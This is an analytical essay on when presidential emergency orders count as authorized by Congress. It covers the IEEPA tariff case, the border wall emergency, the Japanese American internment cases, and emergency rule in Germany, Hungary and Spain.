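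An order can therefore be lawful even when Congress has plainly forbidden it. Tribe calls the exclusive power the Court found "puzzlingly broad and fuzzy". He also thinks the justices, in settling a dispute between two branches of government, gave almost no weight to the family, who lost their statutory right to describe their son's birthplace. The exception has stayed narrow so far, but because of it, a court that finds a prohibition must also ask whether Congress had any power over the subject.

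### Tariffs and two words in a statute

In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*, decided on 20 February 2026, the Supreme Court ruled six to three that IEEPA, the statute Carter had used against Iran, did not let a president impose tariffs. The justices wrote seven opinions.

Early in 2025 President Donald Trump declared two emergencies, one over illegal drugs from Canada, Mexico and China and the other over trade deficits. In response to the first, he imposed tariffs of 25 percent on most Canadian and Mexican imports and 10 percent on most Chinese imports. In response to the second, he imposed tariffs of at least 10 percent on imports from all trading partners. He then changed the rates often, and at one point the total on most Chinese goods reached 145 percent. He relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), which lets a president who has declared an emergency "regulate"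 the "importation" of foreign property. Small businesses and 12 states sued, arguing that the power to regulate imports does not include the power to tax them.

The government conceded that a president has no inherent power to impose tariffs in peacetime, because the Constitution gives Congress the power to tax. Justice Brett Kavanaugh, who sided with the president, noted that Trump was claiming only to be in Jackson's authorized category. Del Terzo (2026), in *Article I and the Major Questions Doctrine After Learning Resources*, considers the government's concession the foundation of the whole case. In most disputes it matters whether Congress forbade an act or only failed to mention it, since a president may have some power of his own when Congress is silent. Trump had no such power over peacetime tariffs, so he could win only if the two words authorized them, and nobody needed to decide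 whether Congress had been silent or had forbidden them.

All six justices in the majority joined Roberts's analysis of IEEPA's wording. The statute lists nine things a president may do to foreign transactions, such as investigating, blocking and prohibiting them, but the list does not include the words "tariff" or "duty". "Regulate" does not normally include taxing. For example, the Securities and Exchange Commission can regulate trading in securities, but the government agreed that it cannot tax that trading. The government could not name any statute in which a power to regulate included a power to tax. IEEPA also covers exports, which the Constitution forbids the government to tax, so the government's reading would have made part of the statute unconstitutional. No president had used IEEPA for tariffs in nearly half a century.

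### The major questions doctrine

Roberts also relied on the major questions doctrine, the rule that a claim of vast delegated power needs clear authorization from Congress. Only Justices Neil Gorsuch and Amy Coney Barrett joined that part of his opinion, so it was a plurality opinion, not a majority one. The Court had applied the doctrine in several recent cases. In 2022 it refused to read a workplace safety law as permission to impose a vaccine mandate on 84 million people, and in 2023 it refused to read a power to "waive or modify" student aid program rules as permission to cancel $430 billion in debt. Roberts justified the doctrine by the separation of powers and by the practical point that legislators are unlikely to give away an enormous power in vague language.

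Roberts thought both applied strongly to tariffs. When Congress delegated tariff powers in earlier statutes, it used words like "duty" and attached limits, such as a cap of 15 percent for 150 days or a public investigation beforehand. Under the government's reading, a president could avoid all these limits by declaring an emergency. The government itself had emphasized the stakes, projecting that the tariffs would cut the deficit by $4 trillion. It asked for an exception for emergency statutes, but Roberts refused, quoting Jackson's warning that emergency powers "tend to kindle emergencies". He also refused an exception for foreign affairs, because the power to impose peacetime tariffs belongs to Congress alone.

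The major questions doctrine makes it harder for an order to count as authorized. Jackson accepted implied authorization, but under the plurality's approach, vague statutory language that might be enough to authorize a minor order is not enough for a momentous one. This is compatible with Jackson's framework, because his presumption in the president's favor applies only after a court has found authorization, and the doctrine concerns how courts find it.

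Gorsuch and Barrett disagreed about what the doctrine is for. Gorsuch thinks it protects Congress's powers from the executive by requiring Congress to speak clearly before it gives a major power away. Barrett thinks it is part of the ordinary reading of a statute in context. She argued that a judge who rejects the most natural reading because he would prefer Congress to make the big decisions is making policy himself. Del Terzo finds Gorsuch's approach easier to apply in advance, because a lawyer can start by asking whether the president would have any power left without the statute. Kavanaugh doubted this would be simple, citing Jackson's own complaint that lawyers use words like "inherent" without fixed meanings.

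### How the other justices read the statute

Justice Elena Kagan, joined by Sonia Sotomayor and Ketanji Brown Jackson, thought the Court did not need the major questions doctrine. She had opposed it in earlier cases as a way to override laws that Congress had deliberately written broadly. In *Learning Resources*, she noted that IEEPA has nine verbs and 11 objects, which combine into 99 powers, such as blocking a transfer or prohibiting an acquisition. Apart from the one in dispute, none of these powers raises revenue. A quota on imports would fit well among them, but a tariff would be "the odd man out". She added that eight presidents between 1977 and 2024 had used IEEPA for other purposes and had relied on the trade statutes for tariffs.

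Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson wrote separately that the Court should also consult congressional committee reports. The Senate's report on IEEPA described this part of the law as a power "to control or freeze property transactions where a foreign interest is involved", a description that does not suggest taxation.

Gorsuch accused Kagan of inconsistency. He said she had read broad language generously in the executive's favor in the cases about vaccines, power plants and student loans, and that IEEPA's language was broad too. Kagan replied that she had used the same method each time and that the statutes were different. She may well be right, but the exchange shows that a judge's method does not settle the classification in advance, because judges also have to decide which parts of the context matter.

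Kavanaugh, joined by Clarence Thomas and Samuel Alito, thought the statute clearly authorized the tariffs. His best evidence was historical. In 1971 President Richard Nixon put a 10 percent surcharge on most imports, and a specialized appeals court upheld it in 1975 under an older statute that also used the words "regulate" and "importation". In 1976 the Supreme Court let President Gerald Ford charge fees on imported oil under a power to "adjust the imports". Congress reused the older statute's words in IEEPA in 1977, and Kavanaugh argued that anyone reading them at the time would have understood them to include tariffs. He also found the majority's result odd, because everyone agreed that a president could use IEEPA to block all imports from China, but under the majority's reading he could not charge a one-dollar tariff on them.

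Roberts answered that a single lower-court decision, whose limits that court had stressed, did not give the words a settled meaning. Nixon had not cited the older statute when he imposed the surcharge, and government lawyers raised it only after importers sued. A House committee had complained in 1977 that presidents had turned that statute into something quite different from what Congress intended. A ban on imports is harsher than a one-dollar tariff, but the tariff gives the president money that Congress never voted to raise.

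Kavanaugh also relied on a footnote about *Curtiss-Wright* in Robert Jackson's steel opinion. Jackson had noted there that the strict limits on delegating power over internal affairs do not apply to external affairs, and had quoted the earlier Court on the "unwisdom" of making Congress set narrow standards for the latter. Kavanaugh concluded that courts should read foreign affairs statutes as written, without requiring special clarity. But the footnote is about how much power Congress may give the president, while the tariff dispute was about how much it had given. Kavanaugh connected these questions by arguing that the major questions doctrine exists partly to enforce limits on delegation, so it should apply less strictly where those limits do. This answers only one of Roberts's two justifications, because legislators might still be unlikely to hand over their power to tax by implication.

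Kavanaugh's two main precedents were *Dames & Moore* and *Hamdi v. Rumsfeld* (2004). In *Hamdi*, the Court let the government detain an American citizen who had joined the Taliban, although the resolution authorizing force after 11 September did not mention detention. The leading opinion treated detention as a basic part of waging war. Kavanaugh argued that tariffs are just as basic a part of regulating imports, and that both cases would probably have come out differently if the Court had demanded clear authorization. His argument is a serious problem for anyone who wants one test for all orders. The best answer is that the president had some constitutional power of his own in those cases, as commander in chief or in dealing with foreign governments, whereas the president had conceded that he had none over tariffs.

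Kagan's reading is the most persuasive of the three, because it explains the list in the statute and does not depend on a disputed doctrine. But four appeals court judges and three justices took Kavanaugh's view, and the government had collected the tariffs for about a year before the Supreme Court ruled. Kavanaugh predicted that refunding the money would be a "mess". He also thought that other statutes, with more procedural steps, might justify most of the same tariffs, so that the president had merely "checked the wrong statutory box". If so, the same tariff could be authorized under one statute but not under another, and classifying it would require knowing which statute the president had invoked and whether he had followed its procedures.

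### Why silence is hard to read

An argument from acquiescence assumes that Congress could have objected if it wanted to. That assumption became much less safe after *INS v. Chadha* (1983). The National Emergencies Act of 1976 sets the rules for declaring and ending the emergencies that give a president access to powers like those in IEEPA. The Act originally let the two houses end an emergency by passing a concurrent resolution, which does not go to the president. A president who declared an emergency therefore needed at least one house to tolerate it.

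*Chadha* concerned a different law, under which one house could overrule the attorney general's decision to let a deportable immigrant stay. The Court struck down that power. As Tribe explains, it held that Congress can change the law only through the Constitution's procedure, in which both houses pass a measure and present it to the president. The method for ending emergencies had the same defect. In 1985 Congress replaced it with a joint resolution, which the president can veto, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house.

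If every member votes, a president can keep an emergency in force with the support of 34 of the 100 senators or 146 of the 435 representatives. An emergency lapses after a year unless the president renews it. In *Learning Resources*, Roberts observed that dozens of emergencies under IEEPA are still in force, including the one declared in 1979 over the Iranian hostages.

Roberts concluded that only a veto-proof majority could restrain a president who had used IEEPA in this way. Kavanaugh disagreed, pointing out that Congress votes every year on most appropriations, the laws that let the government spend money, and that either house can refuse to fund something. Congress had used this power to stop the transfer of prisoners from Guantánamo into the United States and to cut off aid to the Contra rebels in Nicaragua. This is a fair reply when a president needs money for a project, but it is weaker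 for tariffs, which bring money in. Spending bills also cover so many subjects that a house may have to risk shutting down other parts of the government to oppose one policy.

Congress can approve an executive order after the president has issued it, usually by passing a statute but in rare circumstances by doing nothing, according to *Executive Orders*, a guide for members of Congress (Richards 2021). Since *Chadha*, though, a court that infers approval from inaction may be mistaking the support of a minority just large enough to sustain a veto for the approval of Congress.

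### The border wall emergency of 2019

The clearest example is President Trump's emergency over the Mexican border in his first term. He had asked Congress for $5.7 billion for a border wall. After a 35-day partial government shutdown, Congress gave him $1.375 billion for fencing. On 15 February 2019 he signed that spending law and, the same day, declared a national emergency. The declaration let him use a statute that allows the secretary of defense, in an emergency that requires the armed forces, to redirect military construction money to projects needed to support them. The administration moved about $3.6 billion under that statute.

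Congress had never before passed a resolution to end an emergency. The House voted 245 to 182 to end this one, and the Senate voted 59 to 41. Trump vetoed the resolution on 15 March. The House then voted 248 to 181 to override him, 38 votes short of two-thirds. Both houses passed a second resolution in September. Trump vetoed that one too, and the Senate failed to override him.

Lawyers could argue for any of Jackson's categories. The government had a good starting point for calling the spending authorized, because Congress had passed the laws on emergencies and military construction and had changed neither. Its argument then depended on whether a wall for the border police was a project needed to support soldiers. Opponents could answer that Congress had considered how much to spend on the wall and had enacted a law providing $1.375 billion. A court could infer from that law, as Jackson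 had from statutes in 1952, that the president could not take the rest from elsewhere. A judge who found neither argument convincing would have to call Congress silent, although majorities of both houses had twice voted against the emergency.

Those votes did not put the wall in the forbidden category, because under *Chadha* a vetoed measure is not law and cannot forbid anything. Tribe criticizes a similar argument by TransCanada, the company behind the Keystone XL oil pipeline. After President Barack Obama vetoed a bill to approve the pipeline, the company claimed in court that the bill still expressed "the will of Congress". Jackson's phrase about the "implied will of Congress" and the remark in *Dames & Moore* that Congress had not even passed a resolution against the Iranian settlement both make this mistake easy to make.

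But a vetoed resolution is still evidence of whether Congress acquiesced. If a president claims that it did, two majority votes against him refute the claim. The votes could not make the spending unlawful, but they did prevent the government from defending it by arguing that Congress had accepted it.

The Supreme Court never settled the matter. A federal appeals court ruled in 2020 that the military construction statute did not cover the wall, but as Del Terzo notes, courts largely avoided the merits before President Joe Biden took office and cancelled the funding. Del Terzo thinks the government's position would be even weaker after the tariff case. The Constitution allows money to leave the Treasury only under an appropriation made by law, so a president has no power of his own to spend the money if the statute does not authorize it.

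### Are the categories worth keeping?

Critics have focused on the silent category. Coenen and Sullivan looked at every federal decision that cited the steel case and found about 100 that applied Jackson's categories. At most 15 of them engaged with the silent category, and several of those mentioned it only in passing. The judges who engaged with it used at least four methods. Some treated silence as authorization. Others looked for acquiescence, searched related laws and records for Congress's attitude, or asked whether the act was close to the president's own constitutional duties.

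More often, courts avoided the silent category. They stretched a vague statute until it seemed to authorize or forbid the act, relied on a precedent instead of doing the analysis, or dismissed the case as unsuitable for judges. Coenen and Sullivan suspect that judges avoid the category because nobody has explained how to decide cases in it, and that their avoidance keeps an explanation from developing.

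Tribe blames Jackson's opinion for not identifying which presidential acts are void unless Congress approves them first and which are valid unless Congress objects. Judges therefore have no baseline for interpreting Congress's silence and end up guessing what a body with hundreds of members intended. Tribe points out that a year after the steel case, Jackson mocked this kind of guesswork as "psychoanalysis".

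Bellia (2002), in *Executive Power in Youngstown's Shadows*, goes further and denies that the categories are a framework at all. She argues that the Constitution either gives the president a power or does not, and that silence from Congress cannot create one. She would have courts read statutes by the ordinary rules, without straining to protect Congress, and if no statute authorizes the act, ask whether the Constitution does. This is close to Justice Black's position in 1952 and simpler than Jackson's. But it leaves judges with the same difficult question about the president's own powers, and it helps them little with cases like *Dames & Moore*, where a long practice was the main evidence of what those powers were.

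Most of the critics would revise the categories rather than discard them. Tribe proposes a "friendly amendment" under which a court would still ask what Congress had done, but would also consider individual rights and the powers of the states. He thinks Jackson could have decided the steel case without inferring any opposition from Congress, because the government had taken private property and the Fifth Amendment required a law for that. On this view, when an order takes away someone's property or liberty, Congress's silence counts against the president.

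Coenen and Sullivan would judge acts in the silent category on two scales: how receptive Congress seems to have been, and how closely the act fits the president's own constitutional role. Courts should usually uphold an act that scores high on both and strike down one that scores low on both. The Iranian settlement would do well, and the border wall would do badly if a court had found Congress silent about it. Coenen and Sullivan admit that mixed scores would still be hard, but a judge would at least have to explain which scale decided the case.

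There is also a good argument for keeping the categories as they are. Bellia notes that many scholars of foreign affairs law value them, including Louis Henkin, who called Jackson's opinion a starting point for discussing powers that Congress and the president share. She accepts that the steel case probably deters some unlawful conduct. The categories also force a government to name the source of its power. In 1952 its lawyers had to admit that no statute authorized the seizure, so they could rely only on the Constitution. They could rely only on the statute in the tariff case, where they had to admit that the Constitution gave the president no power to impose tariffs in peacetime.

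## Why should legislative authorization affect deference at all?

Congress can authorize a cruel order, and a president acting without its authorization can be right. Someone who defers more to authorized orders therefore needs a reason to think that authorization makes an order safer to follow.

One answer comes from *Between Civil Libertarianism and Executive Unilateralism*, in which Issacharoff and Pildes (2004) studied how American courts had handled emergency measures since the Civil War. They concluded that judges rarely decided for themselves how serious a threat was or how much liberty people should have in a crisis. Instead, judges asked whether Congress had endorsed the measure. If Congress had, they usually accepted the measure. If not, they struck it down or examined it more closely. Issacharoff and Pildes call this an institutional process approach, because judges check how the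 government reached its decision and leave the merits to Congress and the president.

### The wartime cases

Their history begins with *Ex parte Milligan* (1866). A military commission had sentenced to death Lambdin Milligan, an Indiana civilian who belonged to an armed group sympathetic to the South. All nine justices agreed that the army could not try a civilian where the ordinary courts were open, but they split five to four over why. The majority held that the Constitution protected Milligan in war as in peace, which implied that even Congress could not have authorized his military trial. Chief Justice Salmon Chase and three other justices would have held only that Congress had not authorized such trials and had implicitly prohibited them. Chase wanted to leave Congress free to allow them in a future rebellion, when local judges might side with the rebels.

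According to Issacharoff and Pildes, Chase's approach won. The majority's opinion caused a public uproar, and two years later the Court accepted a law that took away its power to hear a similar case brought by a newspaper editor. In 1942 the Court upheld the military trial of German saboteurs because Congress had authorized such trials. It declined to say whether the president could have ordered them on his own authority.

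Sunstein (2004), in *Minimalism at War*, drew on this pattern to advise judges. He would require clear authorization from Congress before the executive intrudes on interests that have a strong claim to constitutional protection. He argues that voters punish a president severely for failing to keep them safe, which gives the president an incentive to take excessive or even unconstitutional precautions. Discussion among the president's own officials tends to make this worse. Sunstein expects Congress to approve a measure when there is a good argument for it, so requiring approval should protect liberty with little loss of security.

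This argument holds only if agreement between the branches is evidence against abuse, legislators answer to voters for what they authorize, and an outsider can check the authorization without judging the emergency.

### Is agreement between the branches good evidence?

The president answers to a national electorate, while senators and representatives answer to states and districts and serve terms of different lengths. Issacharoff and Pildes argue that this gives the branches different interests, and that time usually passes between the president's decision and the vote in Congress. A measure that benefits only the president should therefore have trouble passing.

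Legislative approval is weaker evidence that an order is justified if the legislature would often approve abusive orders too. Suppose, for illustration, that half the emergency orders a president wants are justified and half are abusive. If a legislature authorizes 90 percent of the justified orders and 30 percent of the abusive ones, an authorized order has a 75 percent chance of being justified. If the president's allies run the legislature and authorize 99 percent of the justified orders and 80 percent of the abusive ones, that chance falls to 55 percent. But an order those allies refused would have less than a 5 percent chance of being justified. A friendly legislature's refusal is therefore much stronger evidence against an order than its approval is for one.

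Political parties make this a practical problem. "Separation of Parties, Not Powers" (2006), by Daryl Levinson and Richard Pildes, argues that the branches compete mainly when different parties control them. Since 1832, one party has controlled both the presidency and Congress more often than not. In those years, many legislators share the president's program and depend on his popularity for their own reelection, so their agreement with him adds much less than a second opinion should.

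Party loyalty does not settle every vote, however. Issacharoff and Pildes list several occasions after the attacks of 11 September 2001 when Congress resisted a president whose party controlled it. It barred funding for a Pentagon data-analysis program unless the Defense Department reported on the program's effects on civil liberties, and bipartisan opposition stopped a proposed extension of the Patriot Act, the surveillance law passed in October 2001. In 2019, a Senate with a Republican majority voted against President Trump's border wall emergency. *Intraparty Conflict and the Separation of Powers* (Elinson, 2023) argues that scholars have paid too little attention to such conflicts within parties. In a draft on the same subject, Elinson adds that Congress has not mounted a sustained defense of its powers even when the opposing party controlled it. It therefore helps to know which party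 controls each branch, but the record of who voted for the measure is better evidence.

The branches can also agree for reasons unrelated to party. Sunstein points out that elections protect people best when a measure burdens many of them. If it burdens a small and unpopular group, legislators may have the same incentive as the president to support it. When both branches are responding to the same fear, their judgments are not independent evidence.

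### Who answers for the decision?

Voters can hold a legislator accountable for voting for an emergency power. They may find it much harder to assign blame if a president acts alone and Congress only complains. This accountability has some value even when Congress decides badly, because the public knows whom to remove and which law to repeal.

Legislators often avoid voting on authorization. *Judicial Restraint and the New War Powers* (2016) describes ten failed federal lawsuits in which members of Congress, as many as 110 in one suit, challenged presidential wars. Majorities of both houses eventually supported those wars through bills or appropriations, after the fighting had made it awkward to refuse.

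Old statutes weaken accountability further. The Bush administration's defenders cited the law behind the 1942 saboteur trials as authority for military commissions in 2001, but Congress had last reenacted that law in 1950, and almost nobody who had voted for it was still in office. Issacharoff and Pildes ask whether courts should require new approval from Congress in such cases but do not answer. A recent vote on a specific power is better evidence of support than an old vote on a general one.

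Some critics think congressional approval is often a fiction. Issacharoff and Pildes reply that it is a "healthy" fiction, because even judges who find approval too easily still treat Congress as having the last word, so Congress can step in and stop the president. But they concede in a footnote that Congress might first have to override a veto. Weitzman (2021), in *Back to Good*, argues that this hurdle has upset the balance in the National Emergencies Act. The fiction is healthy only if Congress can correct it. When the president can veto the correction, a judge who infers approval too generously may be giving the president that power permanently.

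### Can an outsider check it?

Judges, junior officials and AI systems seldom have the intelligence reports that a president has, so they cannot judge whether an action is necessary. The most practical reason for making deference depend on authorization is that they can read a statute and might be able to tell whether it authorizes the action.

The case of Jose Padilla shows how the substitution works. The government arrested Padilla, an American citizen, in Chicago and held him without trial as an "enemy combatant". In 2002 a federal judge examined closely whether Congress had authorized the detention, because a statute forbade detaining citizens "except pursuant to an Act of Congress". He found authority in the resolution Congress had passed a week after the September 11 attacks. On the facts, he required only that the government have "some evidence" that Padilla was an enemy combatant.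 The following year an appeals court read the same resolution and found no authority to detain a citizen seized on American soil. The Supreme Court later set that ruling aside because Padilla had sued in the wrong district. None of the judges had to decide how dangerous Padilla was, but they disagreed about what Congress had authorized.

Congress can make it easier to check whether an order is authorized. Menon (2026), writing about financial regulation, proposes "legible emergency powers", under which a statute would define the facts that trigger a power, limit the tools an agency can use and require openness from the moment it acts. An outsider could then compare the order with a list. The Miller Center's *Emergencies, Congress, and the Executive* explains that an overly specific definition may restrict the president too much in a crisis that nobody foresaw. But if the definition is vague,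 the outsider has to judge whether the emergency is real, because the statute applies whenever it is.

### The case for trusting the executive

In *Crisis Governance in the Administrative State* (2009), Posner and Vermeule count Issacharoff, Pildes and Sunstein among the "Madisonians", after James Madison, who expected Congress to deliberate and restrain the executive. Posner and Vermeule think this expectation is "hopelessly optimistic" in a crisis. They prefer the account of Carl Schmitt, a German legal theorist of the Weimar period who later joined the Nazi Party. Schmitt thought legislatures and courts "come too late" to crises in a modern state.

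Posner and Vermeule argue that legislators have little reason to prepare for a crisis in advance, because no party gains much from a law about a remote danger. Once the crisis arrives, they have a reason to act but lack the information, and the procedures and large membership that help them deliberate in quiet times slow them down. The executive therefore acts first, usually under an old statute written for something else. In 1933 President Franklin Roosevelt regulated the banks under the Trading with the Enemy Act of 1917. In 2008 officials rescued the insurer AIG under a 1932 statute that allowed loans, so they had to structure what was in effect a purchase as a loan.

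Congress then passes a new law giving the executive most of what it wants. On this view legislators are behaving rationally, because they know that they understand the threat poorly and that delay may be disastrous, so they have "no real choice but to hand the reins to the executive". Requiring clear authorization would then either slow the government at the worst time or produce an approval that means little.

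Their own examples weaken both parts of the objection. Congress authorized force within a week of the 2001 attacks. In 2008 the House rejected the Treasury's plan to buy $700 billion of troubled assets, markets fell sharply, and Congress passed a revised version about two weeks after the original proposal. Because even a week can matter a great deal, officials may have to act before the legislature votes. That is a reason to allow temporary action until the vote, which most Madisonians already accept.

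Congress also changed the executive's requests before approving them. After the 2001 attacks, the White House asked for authority to "deter and pre-empt terrorism" in general, but Congress limited the resolution to those connected with the attacks. It put an expiry date on parts of the Patriot Act. In 2008 it added oversight of the Treasury, along with some powers the administration had not requested. Posner and Vermeule's summary is that the executive asks to take three steps forward and Congress lets it take two. The third step may be the abusive one, and an outsider can notice the executive taking it anyway by comparing the order with the final statute.

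Their argument about information is harder to answer. The executive may know things it cannot safely tell Congress, and legislators cannot independently check what it does tell them. But the same secrecy makes it easier for the executive to exaggerate or invent a threat. *Manufactured Emergencies* (2020) warns that partisanship, gridlock and the manipulation of information have made it easy and tempting for presidents to create crises to claim extraordinary power. Superior information is a much stronger reason to let the executive propose a measure and act briefly than to let it decide alone that the measure should continue.

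During the coronavirus pandemic, Posner and Vermeule wrote in Lawfare's *The Executive Unbound, Pandemic Edition* that they had never thought a president could do whatever he wanted at any time. They said crises were a special case, though one whose effects could outlast the crisis. The pandemic fits their theory only in part, because in the first months of 2020, courts, legislatures and regional governments in many countries limited what national executives did.

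### The internment of Japanese Americans

The internment of Japanese Americans during World War II is the worst case in American history for the institutional-process argument, because both branches supported it. In February 1942 President Roosevelt authorized military commanders to exclude people from designated areas, and within about a month Congress made it a crime to disobey their restrictions. Both houses passed the law by voice vote with almost no debate. The army removed more than 110,000 people of Japanese ancestry from the West Coast, most of them American citizens, and the government held them in camps. Issacharoff and Pildes acknowledge that the policy rested on stereotypes and fear, and call it "a powerful counterexample" to the idea that involving two branches is enough to prevent excess.

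The group's political weakness explains much of the failure. Federal law barred Japanese immigrants from becoming citizens, so they could not vote. Issacharoff and Pildes contrast them with Germans on the East Coast and with the Japanese population of Hawaii, which had more political power and largely escaped removal. Few members of Congress risked losing votes by supporting the policy.

On 18 December 1944 the Supreme Court decided two cases about the wartime exclusion and detention of Japanese Americans. Fred Korematsu, a citizen born in California, had stayed in his home area in defiance of an exclusion order. In *Korematsu v. United States* the Court upheld his conviction by six votes to three. The majority could not conclude that the exclusion was "beyond the war power of Congress and the Executive" at the time they ordered it. In *Ex parte Endo* the Court unanimously ordered the release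 from a camp of Mitsuye Endo, a citizen whose loyalty the government did not dispute. The justices noted that neither the statute nor the executive orders mentioned a power to detain. Because these measures were meant to prevent espionage and sabotage, the Court would not read into them a power to hold someone who posed no such danger.

| | *Korematsu* | *Endo* |
|---|---|---|
| **What the government had done** | Excluded a citizen from his home area | Held a loyal citizen in a camp |
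| **What the Court found Congress had done** | Endorsed the exclusion | Said nothing about detention |
| **Result** | Conviction upheld, six to three | Release ordered, unanimously |

Issacharoff and Pildes think lawyers remember *Korematsu* and forget *Endo*. The army had completed the removals two years earlier, so the practical question in December 1944 was whether the government could keep people in the camps, and the prisoners won on that question. The correction is fair, but it makes the record look better than it was. Endo had gone to court in July 1942 and waited more than two years for a ruling. The government announced the end of the exclusion the day before the decision, perhaps because it knew how the Court would rule.

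A more useful lesson from *Endo* is that the officials who ran the camps could have noticed in spring 1942 the gap in authorization that the Court relied on in 1944. The 1942 statute punished people who entered, remained in or left a military area against orders, but it did not mention camps. Checking authorization would not have stopped the removals, but it might have led officials to object early to the imprisonment, which lasted far longer.

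Even that depends on how the official interpreted Congress's actions. Justice Owen Roberts agreed that Endo should go free, but he thought Congress had known about the detentions and funded them through its appropriations. He would have held the detentions unconstitutional. On his reading of the appropriations, *Endo* would have been an authorized case like *Korematsu*, and a test based only on authorization would have favored the government in both.

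Congress later paid reparations to the survivors, and in 1983 a federal court vacated Korematsu's conviction because the government had withheld evidence from the courts. In 2018 the Supreme Court said that *Korematsu* was "gravely wrong the day it was decided".

### Germany in 1933 and Hungary in 2020

The German Enabling Act of 23 March 1933 is an extreme example of an authorized abuse. It let Hitler's cabinet make laws for four years without the Reichstag, including laws that departed from the constitution. The Reichstag approved it by 444 votes to 94, well over the two-thirds required for a constitutional change. Only the Social Democrats voted against it. The government had already arrested or driven into hiding the Communist deputies and some of the Social Democrats, and Nazi paramilitaries stood in and around the hall during the vote.

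After the Enabling Act, almost everything the cabinet did was authorized on paper. But an observer could see what was wrong with the authorization without judging the supposed Communist threat, because the arrests and the armed men were public. The act also went further than an ordinary authorization. Congress in 1942 approved a particular kind of measure and kept its power over the next one, whereas the Reichstag let the cabinet authorize itself. Comparing the cabinet's orders with the law could then reveal nothing, because the cabinet could write the law.

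Germany had also suffered from the opposite problem. Ferejohn (2012) describes two periods in which the Weimar Republic's ordinary legislative process stopped working and governments ruled through the emergency provision. When a legislature cannot act, the executive is left to govern without it, and a law like the Enabling Act may look like a solution. The Niskanen Center concludes that legislatures need to supervise emergency powers continuously rather than only vote on them at the start.

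Hungary's case is less extreme and more relevant to a working democracy. On 30 March 2020 its parliament passed a coronavirus law by 137 votes to 53. The law let Prime Minister Viktor Orbán's government suspend statutes and depart from them by decree, with no end date, though parliament could withdraw the power. It also made spreading falsehoods that hindered the response to the epidemic punishable by up to five years in prison. The opposition took its seats, spoke and voted freely, but Orbán's party and its small ally held two-thirds of the seats, so the government didn't need votes from any other party.

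Some of the decrees had little to do with disease. One turned part of Göd, a town with an opposition mayor and a large Samsung factory, into a special economic zone and gave the factory's local taxes to the county, which Orbán's party controlled. Parliament repealed the law in June, earlier than many critics had predicted, but the government soon used other emergency laws to rule by decree again. The supermajority rule should have ensured broad agreement, but it failed because one political alliance could meet it alone.

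Both laws had warning signs that an outsider could have recognized without expert knowledge of the emergency. Each gave broad power over many subjects, and each owed its majority either to coerced votes or to the government's own supporters. An authorization with these features deserves much less weight than one that opponents of the government freely supported.

### Parliamentary systems

Hungary has a parliamentary system, in which the executive usually controls the legislature by design. A prime minister holds office because a majority of the chamber supports him, and losing a vote on an important emergency bill may bring down his government, so his supporters have a strong reason to pass it. Issacharoff and Pildes recognized that their argument drew on the American separation of powers, and left open whether courts elsewhere should give the same weight to a legislature's approval.

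Their evidence suggests that approval is not the only safeguard. They cite the historian Brian Simpson, who argued that Britain had the best civil liberties record of any Western democracy during the Second World War. Simpson attributed this to distrust and rivalry between the intelligence services and other parts of the government. The constitutional scholar Bruce Ackerman prefers the parliamentary model for other countries, as long as independent institutions such as a constitutional court constrain the cabinet and the chamber.

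Stephen Gardbaum, in an abstract posted on Election Law Blog, extends the point about parties to every form of government and adds that the method of voting shapes the party system. Under proportional representation, a prime minister often needs coalition partners, who have different voters and can leave the coalition, so their consent is better evidence than that of his own party.

Spain had such a government in 2020. Its constitution let the cabinet declare a state of alarm for 15 days, after which the lower house had to agree to each extension. Pedro Sánchez's minority coalition won six extensions, but support for them fell from 321 of the 350 members in March to 177 in the last vote in June. Each vote showed outsiders how far agreement still extended beyond the government's supporters. In 2021 Spain's Constitutional Court ruled, six to five, that the general lockdown had been unconstitutional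 despite these votes, because such a severe restriction required declaring a different kind of emergency, which the house had to approve in advance.

According to the Cato Institute, nine out of ten countries have constitutions that formally empower the government to declare an emergency, and the United States is an exception. In those countries an order may have constitutional authority without any statute, so it would be a mistake to call it unauthorized just because the legislature has not acted. The American reason for checking authorization still applies, which is that someone who does not depend on the executive should have agreed to the measure. In a parliamentary system that may be a coalition partner, the opposition, a second chamber or a court.

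### What has anyone measured?

Issacharoff and Pildes rely on famous cases and admit there are few of them. Nobody appears to have published a quantitative study of whether legislative authorization predicts how courts rule on emergency measures.

The closest work is *The Supreme Court During Crisis* (Epstein, Ho and colleagues, 2005), which analyzed every civil rights and liberties case the Supreme Court decided over six decades. It compared decisions made during wars and other crises with those made in peacetime. The justices were more likely to rule against rights in wartime, but only in cases unrelated to the war. Epstein and colleagues suggested that in cases about the war itself, justices stop balancing liberty against security and instead check whether the democratic branches followed the right process. This would fit the institutional-process account well, but they offered it as a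 conjecture to explain a surprising result.

*Federal Judges & Presidential Power* (Ducat and Dudley, 1989) tested whether party and the appointing president influenced judges' votes in presidential-power cases at every level of the federal courts after the Second World War. More recently, SCOTUSblog asked whether the Supreme Court under Chief Justice Roberts defers to presidents more than earlier Courts did, and its preliminary answer was that "it's complicated".

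Even if someone studied authorization, the results would be hard to interpret. Coenen and Sullivan suspect that judges who want to uphold a measure often stretch a statute to find that Congress authorized it. If so, the data would show a strong link between authorization and being upheld that the judges themselves had created. The study would also measure only what courts accept. To learn whether authorized measures are less abusive, a researcher would need a separate standard of abuse and would need to count measures that no one challenged.

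### Necessary without being sufficient

The internment and the Enabling Act show that legislative authorization is not enough to justify obedience. Both cases are consistent with a more modest rule, under which strong deference requires authorization but some acts remain forbidden whatever the legislature has said. The evidence about friendly legislatures supports this rule, because their refusals are informative even when their approvals are not. A missing authorization can therefore still count heavily against an order.

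After the Supreme Court ruled against President George W. Bush's military commissions in *Hamdan*, Congress passed a law that authorized new ones and denied prisoners at Guantánamo the right to habeas corpus. Fiss argues in *The Perils of Minimalism* that the Court's habit of resting such decisions on statutes led Congress to enact laws depriving the prisoners of basic rights. In *Boumediene v. Bush* (2008), the Court held the denial of habeas corpus unconstitutional, although Congress and the president had agreed to it. Posner and Vermeule point out that even then the Court did not order anyone's release.

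Chase pointed out in 1866 that a fixed prohibition written in calm times may rule out something a country badly needs in a catastrophe, because the people who write it will not foresee every case. That is a good reason to keep the list of prohibitions short, but some are still needed because requiring legislative authorization does not protect a minority when both branches agree to persecute it.

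Robert Jackson, who wrote the three categories eight years later, dissented in *Korematsu*. He doubted that judges could ever assess a military claim of necessity, since the evidence would be secret and the assumptions impossible to prove. But he thought a court that approved the exclusion would do more lasting harm than the order itself, because the principle would lie about "like a loaded weapon" for any later authority with a plausible claim of urgent need. He argued that the army could not ask courts to help enforce an order that had no place in constitutional law, even though Congress had made it a crime to disobey. He did not suggest that courts should have tried to stop the army.

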